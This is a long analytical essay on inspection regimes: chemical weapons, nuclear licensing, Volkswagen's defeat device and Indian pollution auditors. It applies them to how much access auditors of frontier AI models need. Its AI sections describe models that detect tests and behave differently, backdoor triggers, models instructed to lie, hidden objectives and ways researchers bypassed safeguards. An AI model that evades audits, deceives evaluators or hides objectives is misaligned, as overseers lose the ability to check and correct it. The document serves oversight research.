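On a routine visit, inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration and that it is not making chemical weapons agents. Plant staff normally take any samples while the inspectors watch. The team can set its analysis software to report only chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the rest of the company's recipe stays secret.

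Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that member's territory, and the convention gives the accused state no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state can negotiate the site's boundary, but it must give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Until then, they can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

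Once inspectors are inside, managed access lets the host remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment with shrouds. The host can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a particular room. If the host withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it isn't being used for a prohibited purpose, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

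The host can also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, if the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings and the inspectors may enter five. If one building hides a weapons laboratory, they have a 25% chance of picking it. If three do, the chance of picking at least one is about 60%. The host keeps 15 buildings private, but it doesn't know in advance which 15, so hiding anything in any building risks discovery.

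The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, so the US law that implements it requires a warrant if a site's owner does not consent. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that gives no right of refusal. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even though governments accused one another of violations. States have practiced managed access many times, but no challenge inspection has tested it on a state with a weapon to hide.

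### Licences, bargains and closed doors

In law, sole control creates none of these duties by itself. Section 50.70 binds a company because it holds or wants a licence. When Congress first let private companies own reactors in 1954, it required them to obtain a licence, so allowing access was one of the conditions of entering the business. A chemical company must allow access because its government signed a treaty and passed a law to carry it out.

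The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest evidence against sole control as the legal basis for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they never accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers open only the civilian facilities they choose. The plutonium these eight states hold is as dangerous as anyone else's and as firmly under their control. They have agreed to the least inspection, although they would owe the most if control of a grave hazard were enough to create a legal duty.

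Sole control helps explain why the other states had to bargain for entry. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers without on-site inspectors, because satellites could count the launchers from orbit. But satellites can't weigh plutonium in a storeroom or identify the contents of a chemical tank. States accepted inspectors where looking from outside wasn't enough, as with the village tank.

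### What carries over to AI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites section 50.70 and IAEA safeguards as precedents for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. It proposes that evaluators should see what employees in comparable jobs see, which is close to the NRC's rule. Kierans and colleagues call nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the four industries they study, because both could cause accidents causing more damage than anyone could compensate for.

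Kierans and colleagues report critics' objection that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, does not involve centralised control, clear physical limits or discrete catastrophes. They reply that they are comparing AI with power stations, not bombs. This answers part of the objection, but a power station also has physical limits, and much of an inspector's work is measuring them.

The rules about people and places carry over best to AI companies. A company can give an auditor a desk, a pass and a room from which nobody can copy files. It can also let her choose which records to open, as chemical inspectors choose buildings. If monitoring had failed in 1% of its internal jobs, an auditor who opened 300 logs at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but she would almost certainly miss a failure that happened once in a million jobs.

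The IAEA's accounting does not work for the model itself. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original complete. An auditor also cannot draw a boundary around a secret training method and infer the result from what went in, because the same data can produce models that behave differently. Computer chips are more like nuclear material, since inspectors can count them and measure the electricity they use. Those measurements could help to check a claim about the size of a training run, but not whether the model deceives its users.

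Plutonium also weighs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, whereas a model like Astra may recognise a test and behave differently. And there is no agreed threshold for deceptiveness comparable to the 8 kilograms used for plutonium.

AI auditors also have far less experience to draw on. Engineers first saw cracks like those at Davis-Besse at a French reactor in 1991, and the NRC could apply what it learned at one plant to others of similar design. An AI auditor could not do the same if her contract forbade her to tell one developer what went wrong at another.

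A numerical limit can mislead inspectors. The leak at Davis-Besse stayed below the limit of 1 gallon a minute, and NRC staff gave that as one reason they didn't treat it as a serious safety problem. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. An auditor who only confirms that a model scored below its developer's danger threshold could make the same mistake, particularly if the score keeps rising and nobody has asked why.

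## Diesel cars and Indian factories as tests of outside checking

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The cars were clean in the laboratory, so they passed. A small university team found the first signs of the problem when it drove the cars on ordinary roads. In India, economists ran an experiment in which some factories went on choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, while others were assigned auditors. Both cases test the claim that outsiders can supply evidence that an owner's reports cannot.

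### Three diesels on Californian roads

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are exhaust gases that contribute to smog and asthma attacks. European researchers had found that diesel cars that passed their official tests emitted on average four to seven times the European NOx limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to run similar road tests in the United States. The engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and got about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

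Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three cars for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They rented two from separate agencies and got one from a private owner. Their report doesn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two dirtiest as Volkswagens. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* identifies the other as a BMW.

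The engineers connected a portable gas analyser to each car's exhaust and drove through Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and up a mountain road. They also drove one Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. For comparison, both Volkswagens went through the official test on rollers at the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

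| Test | First Volkswagen (g/km) | Second Volkswagen (g/km) | BMW (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Los Angeles, motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles, city | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego, city | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco, city | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens met the limit easily in the laboratory. On the road, the first exceeded it by 14 to 35 times and the second by 8 to 19 times, depending on the route. The BMW stayed fairly close to the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

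The engineers could rule out several innocent explanations. The portable analyser's readings were within about 5% of the laboratory's on one standard test and 19% on another, and none of the cars showed a fault code. The engineers began each road test with a warm engine, which should have reduced emissions. The Los Angeles city route followed most of the streets that regulators had used to design the official test. The cars carried 150 to 180 kilograms more than in the laboratory, but that could hardly have multiplied the first Volkswagen's emissions by 45.

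Even so, Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that the second Volkswagen's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be conserving the fluid that breaks down NOx. They took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that both Volkswagens were "operating as intended", and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

### From a strange result to an admission

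Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The company blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall could fix it, according to the Congressional Research Service. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) notice of violation, Volkswagen began a recall in December 2014, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found only a limited improvement. The two agencies then made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference.

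Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had given the cars a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015). The software, as described in the EPA's notice, monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering position can help reveal a test because nobody steers a car while its wheels turn on rollers.

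The EPA's September 18 notice covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents related to the scheme, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

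This is a clear example of an owner's reports failing when they mattered most, but the outsiders found only a discrepancy. They did not find the software and could not make anyone explain the results. Getting an explanation took 16 months and two agencies that could keep new cars off the market. In a later slide presentation, West Virginia University (2019) said that serendipity "played a major role" and that California's regulator "carried the torch".

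Regulators could have found the discrepancy, since they could test any car. But carmakers ran most of the compliance tests, and the EPA checked only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the admission, the EPA tested every 2015 and 2016 diesel car model on sale. By November 2 it had accused Volkswagen of using such software, which the law calls a defeat device, in its larger engines too. The EPA already had the access it needed, but Volkswagen could predict its earlier tests.

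### If Volkswagen had kept every car

The West Virginia team needed no permission from Volkswagen because the public could buy or rent its cars. If Volkswagen had instead kept its diesels and run them as taxis, with its own drivers and garages, the team would have had to ask it for a car. Volkswagen could have refused, or lent them one with the clean calibration running all the time. It could also have asked which roads they planned to use, and made the loan conditional on its approval of their report.

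The secret might still have come out. An employee could have talked, or researchers could have measured the taxis' exhaust from the roadside. Regulators could have required the company to supply cars for certification, but the cars would have passed the usual laboratory test. The secret would probably have come out later, and that would have depended much more on someone inside the company.

The actual Volkswagen case is therefore only indirect evidence for a duty of access. It supports letting outsiders run tests that the owner has not planned for, which an invited auditor may not be able to do. If Volkswagen had let an auditor into its own laboratory on an agreed date, the auditor would have concluded that the cars were clean.

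Customers of a closed AI model have less control over a test than someone who rents a car, but more than a taxi passenger. They can choose their own prompts, as the engineers chose their own roads, but the developer can see the prompts and can change the model overnight. Customers have no access to a model that its developer uses only internally.

Even when outsiders are free to test a product, they may not do it. Volkswagen had been selling cars with this software for about five years when the West Virginia team tested them. If Volkswagen had kept sole control of the cars, outsiders would have lost even this late opportunity to test them.

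### Factories that choose their auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The state's High Court introduced the audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Under the usual system, a plant hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure the plant's air and water pollution. The firm then sends its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

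This system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report and close a plant that broke the limits.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a firm known for leniency would win more business. Honest firms also had higher costs, because they had to collect samples and pay a laboratory to analyse them.

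Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose 233 at random for new rules, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules were as follows:

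- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

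Near the end of the second year, the same engineers also made surprise checks at a sample of plants still under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the engineers' measurements at the same chimney or drain.

### What the new rules changed

The worst results under the old rules were for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The repeat checks found only 19% in that range, so the auditors' figure can't be explained by plants aiming just below the limit to save money on filters. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors had been making up readings that looked respectable without standing out.

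Their estimates for all pollutants together give a rough idea of how much an audit could tell the board under each system:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to repeat checks | 44% | 38% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations that auditors missed, at least | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as legal was really over the limit, at least | 34% | 8% |

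The figures in the last two rows are minimums because they assume auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. The new rules did not end false reports, but they made a clean report much more reliable.

The difference cannot be due to better auditors, because firms that worked under both systems at once, as 15 did in the second year, reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. Whatever these auditors felt about their clients, they reported more truthfully when they had less to gain from leniency. This partly answers psychologists' argument that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

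Duflo and colleagues tested the rules as a package, so they cannot say exactly how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone would probably have done little. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 more than skipping the measurements. Without checks, an auditor would still have earned more by taking the higher fee and inventing the readings. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules also jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay.

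Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. The overall estimate depends partly on extreme readings from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

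The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions in pollution. Their owners had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When it found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

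### Later evidence, and other auditors

Gujarat's board decided in 2015 to assign environmental auditors at random, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes experiments of this kind. Two years earlier, clients hired their auditors directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of.

The same four economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat, published as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The board doubled its own inspections at some plants and had to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors had targeted, because the inspectors already had a good idea of where to look. So more visits do little if they go to the wrong places, and although it may be wise to choose auditors by lottery, it is not necessarily wise to choose the places they inspect that way.

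Credit rating agencies have a problem similar to the one in Gujarat's textile factories, because the company whose debt an agency rates usually pays its fee. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, in which investors paid one agency and the rated companies paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Another study found that an agency's internal monitoring staff judged complex debt more accurately than colleagues who dealt with clients.

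Defenders of letting clients pay their auditors usually argue that auditors need a good reputation. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a record of accuracy could charge more. But reputation did not keep American credit ratings reliable before the 2008 financial crisis. A few large firms dominated that market, which is where reputation should matter most, since each firm has more to lose from a scandal. The same conflict of interest can arise when AI developers pick their own evaluators, or hire auditors under the White House accord of 2026.

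### Audits that comfort without informing

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, makes a more general criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). During the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental management. Auditors could not observe everything these organisations did, so they tended to check systems of control instead, such as whether a hospital had a procedure and whether its files showed that staff had followed it.

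Power argues that organisations then learn to produce whatever auditors can check. Sometimes the paperwork has little to do with the real work, so a hospital's records improve without any change on its wards. In other cases, staff put the paperwork first and neglect anything that nobody records. The audit becomes a ritual that reassures the public but gives it little information. Audit failure is also hard to prove. A year without problems after a clean report may be due to good auditing or good luck, and a scandal usually leads to calls for more audits.

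The old system in Gujarat fits this description closely. Auditors filed reports every year in a standard format, and the board gave them little more than a formal review because it did not believe them. For an official who knew the true violation rate, a clean report on particulates should have lowered the estimated chance that the plant exceeded the limit from 59% to 56% at the lowest. The Davis-Besse auditors gave similarly weak reassurance when they praised the cleaning of a reactor lid they had not looked at.

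The experiment weakens Power's argument on one important point. Someone can check whether an audit works by repeating its measurements, and auditors who know this become more honest. But the experiment does not show that audits of management systems can be equally reliable. A second engineer can take another sample from the same chimney, whereas two careful auditors may disagree about whether managers take safety seriously. The experiment also did not test whether the Gujarat auditors gave plants good advice on pollution control.

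Two years is also a short time for a ritual to develop. Duflo and colleagues accept that the effect might fade, for example if the engineers who repeat the readings begin to collude with the auditors.

### When an auditor adds knowledge

An audit is informative only if its report would have been different had something been wrong. An invited audit of Volkswagen's laboratory would not have met this standard. The audits in Gujarat had a similar weakness even under the new rules, because auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off afterwards. The surprise repeat checks reduced this problem but could not remove it, since they covered only a fifth of the readings. For AI, the equivalent of a surprise visit is a test that neither the developer nor the model can detect, which is hard to arrange if the developer runs it.

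Taking the choice of auditor away from the owner also has a drawback, because a randomly assigned auditor may know little about the plant. This matters more when auditing a bank or an AI developer than when checking a chimney's emissions. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. The assignment could still be random among qualified firms, as it was in Gujarat.

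Repeat checks don't need to cover every audit. If each audit has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents the readings at ten plants has an 89% chance of facing at least one repeat check. But an auditor with only three clients, which is plausible with so few frontier developers, would have a 49% chance. Raising that to 89% would require repeating slightly more than half of the audits, and developers would have to admit a second team each time.

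## How much access an auditor of a closed AI model needs

Anyone with a credit card can pay to use a closed AI model, much as the West Virginia engineers rented cars. If customers can find the important faults from outside, the case for requiring developers to let auditors in is much weaker.

### What customers can find out

Independent researchers with customer access have found many flaws in AI models already on sale. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists examples. Some researchers got past a model's safeguards through persuasion, or by writing in languages with little training text. Others removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the developer's own service, using methods that were hard to detect.

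But customers can test only the finished product. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that a product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do. Request limits may also leave a tester with too few results to draw a firm conclusion. Customers also can't run any tests until the model is already on the market.

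Customers also have to accept the terms of service. In 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others banned much of the work that finds such flaws, including attempts to get past safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. After an artist reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

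This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who withheld most details to protect the people involved. They concede that it leaves out anyone the terms had scared away from such research altogether. They add that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but researchers could not know in advance whether it would. Some researchers chose safer topics or shared their results only with friends.

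In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that company policies did not let researchers bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security.

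### Legal protection for testers

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue people who test a model in good faith. Without it, an American developer might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical locks. The second, a technical safe harbor, is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts and to restore any suspended by mistake.

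In return, testers would report flaws promptly, keep the details secret for an agreed period (usually 90 days), leave other people's data alone and avoid harming users. The developer could not be the sole judge of whether a tester had acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's existing policies left that decision to the company alone, and mostly covered ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account.

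Criminals might call themselves researchers to get legal protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a tester actually did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a criminal would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher. This is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for account suspensions, because a later review can't undo the harm if the company wrongly leaves an account open and someone gets dangerous instructions.

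They therefore suggest that universities or nonprofit groups could vet testers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has similarly shared social media data with researchers through the University of Michigan. Vetting would keep out most criminals, but it might also keep out artists who don't belong to an institution.

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard set of protections for good-faith AI testing (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). But a company's promise cannot protect a tester from criminal law, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even as a test.

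These promises require little of a developer, because the testers see only what other customers can see. A developer that refuses to make even these promises can hardly argue that customers can already check its model and that auditors are therefore unnecessary.

### Three audits with different resources

Researchers can test how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, at least with models they fully control. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, amount of data, and computing power. Their auditor was a small neural network called a probe, which they trained on examples with known answers and then scored on new ones. They measured data by the number of queries or recorded replies, and computing power by the size of the probe.

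Goyal and colleagues increased the probe's access to the model in steps. At first, the probe received only the model's answer. Next, it also received numbers showing how strongly the model favoured that answer. Later steps added the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of the three resources 64 times. If two combinations scored equally well, an auditor could substitute one for the other.

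**A fairness audit.** The first task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people:

*fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |*

If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap in approval rates is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. Extra access barely helped, because the gap is calculated from the model's answers.

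An auditor can get a better estimate by sending the model more queries. If the model approves about half of each group, averaging its answers to 100 queries, 50 for each group, gives a typical error of about 0.10. With 10,000 queries, the error falls to about 0.01. A customer could do this without the developer's help, if the terms of service allowed it.

The second task involved a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. The false response was the opposite of the true one but had about the same confidence. A bank could do this to hide an unfair refusal. The probe's task was to detect the false responses from 1,500 small models.

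Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it ranked a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. With full access, it averaged about 0.69. The layer nearest the input still helped, probably because it keeps information about the query that later layers lose.

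This trick resembles Volkswagen's, and an auditor might expose it in a similar way, by repeating a query from an ordinary customer's account and comparing the answers. The probe could not do this, and Goyal and colleagues say other methods might do better with the same resources. But the comparison would work only if the model was on sale and the developer did not recognise the account.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether about 450 statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

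Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor might therefore get most of the benefit from access to a small part of the model's internals, which a developer would accept more readily than full access.

| Task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
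| Spotting false responses | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, if the probe sees more than the answer | Rarely helps |
| Spotting lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13 | Going from 100 to 3,000 replies adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | A probe 25 times larger adds at most 0.035, given 3,000 replies |

### When more data can replace access

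In the fairness audit, a developer could offer more queries instead of access to its model's internals. When the developer was dishonest, no number of queries made up for seeing only the answers. Lie detection fell between these two cases. A probe with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for one with 100 replies and one hidden layer, and 0.98 for one with 3,000 replies and one hidden layer.

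The trade-off between access and data also depended on the model. Probes that used only the text of replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. Extra data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers with Mistral's model, but not with the others. A rule that sets one level of access for every developer might therefore require too much from some and too little from others.

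Charnock and colleagues seem to disagree, since they write that different aspects of access (access to the model, information about it and time to test it) "do not appear to be substitutable". They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were one six-digit number out of a million, an outsider who tried 100,000 random numbers would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. But Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short test, because an auditor who can see the probability of each word needs fewer samples. Both papers are consistent with the view that extra queries can replace deeper access only when the model's answers contain the evidence.

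Most worryingly, Goyal and colleagues found that the lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. When models falsely denied knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On another kind of lie, the probes did no better than chance with two of the models. Extra data often made the results slightly worse. The probes may partly have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help with a model that lies without being told to.

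This weakens the case that deep access is enough. An auditor of a frontier model will rarely have labelled examples of the lies that matter most, and a detector that scores very well on familiar lies could give false reassurance.

The experiments also left out much of what an auditor might want to do, such as fine-tuning a model, reading its training data or interviewing its makers. The models in the first two tasks took only five inputs each, and the researchers could train their probes only because they already knew the right answers.

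### The case for looking inside

A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues comes closer to a real investigation. In this auditing game, teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues recount, investigators with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to the developer's interface did not. The game shows that a competent team can question a model from outside and miss something that other investigators find. It doesn't show that access to the weights alone would have been enough, because the difference could be due to the weights, the training data or the skill of the teams.

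Casper and colleagues had argued in 2024 that such failures were likely. A language model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers who see only its outputs must guess which inputs will reveal a problem. They may also misjudge why the model gave an answer. With access to its internals, testers can search for harmful behaviour more directly. They can also fine-tune the model to check for dangerous abilities that its safety training only hides.

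By January 2026, however, no outside evaluators had tried these white-box methods on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues. The evidence for the methods came from models whose weights were already public. It is reasonable to expect them to work on closed models too, but confirming this requires permission to test them there.

### Levels of access and levels of confidence

An audit can sound thorough without the auditor having seen very much. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that evaluators and developers can say exactly what an evaluation involved:

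| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, versions without safety training, filters that testers can turn off | Basic facts about training data, instructions given to the model, safeguards and company tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the tester's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also detailed testing methods and settings | At least 20 working days |
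| AL3 | Also the model's full internal activity and direct access to its filters | Also the contents of training data, full internal reports and rules for staff access | More than 20 working days |

They call AL1 "black-box" access, but it gives auditors much more than an ordinary customer gets. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in abilities, and AL3 for a very large one, especially if the decision to release the model depends on the results. They think developers could already provide AL2 without much security risk.

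Evaluations have often been much shorter than recommended even for AL1. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo had three days with Astra in 2026. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually don't have time to build new ones or to check whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test was faulty.

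Even an auditor with full access can examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that approves a company's best-known model while a riskier one runs inside the company. An audit can also become outdated when the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Or an audit might find the public service secure even though thieves could more easily steal the weights from the computers used for training.

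Brundage and colleagues therefore grade the confidence that an audit of a whole company can justify. They call their four grades AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed models |
| AAL-2 | Months | Parts of the internals of important systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff across the company | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples |
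| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, any company process, records of how the company uses its computers | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and facilities visited at short notice, by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat, compromised hardware |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly has to rely on what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use, which would expose a developer that gave auditors a specially prepared model. AAL-4 is for cases where a rich and determined company, or a government, might be trying to cheat.

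Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

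One proposal is that AI auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. Judges reasoned similarly about the Liverpool flour dealer who chose not to explain the falling barrel. The threat of a bad report might persuade a developer to open a file, even if no law required it.

The access levels are based on earlier research, expert discussions and a reading of European rules, and the assurance levels partly on auditing in other industries. Neither scale comes from experiments. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the right level depends on the question. An auditor could settle a claim about fairness at AL1 but might need AL3 to look for a backdoor. To check a claim that a company has no undisclosed models, an auditor would need records of its computer use, because the weights of its known models would not reveal another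 one.

### What an auditor could leak

Every form of access creates some security risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They ran three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier AI companies.

They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, since an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or add a backdoor. Read-only access to the weights could let someone steal the whole model. Training records could help a competitor build a similar one. Prompting the model and reading test results carry the lowest overall risk, but prompts can still produce dangerous outputs, and an attacker may learn from test results which safeguards are weak. Stolen passwords and accounts that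 stay open after an audit ends increase all these risks.

Charnock and colleagues add that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An auditor who works for several developers might also, even unintentionally, carry one company's methods to another.

The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements of how often auditors have leaked anything. Google supported the project, though the authors say the views are their own. Most of the incidents Hurel and colleagues describe involved customers, employees, contractors or outside attackers. The incident closest to an audit happened in February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequately restricting access. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

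That leak is a good argument against sending auditors a copy. The de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe avoids this danger, because the weights stay with the developer. The RUSI report and the two auditing papers recommend broadly similar safeguards:

- Auditors see only what they need for their question, and their access expires automatically.
- The developer screens auditors and logs what they do.
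- Auditors examine the most sensitive material in a secure room or on a protected computer that prevents copying.
- Contracts make auditors liable for leaks and require them to report dangerous discoveries privately.

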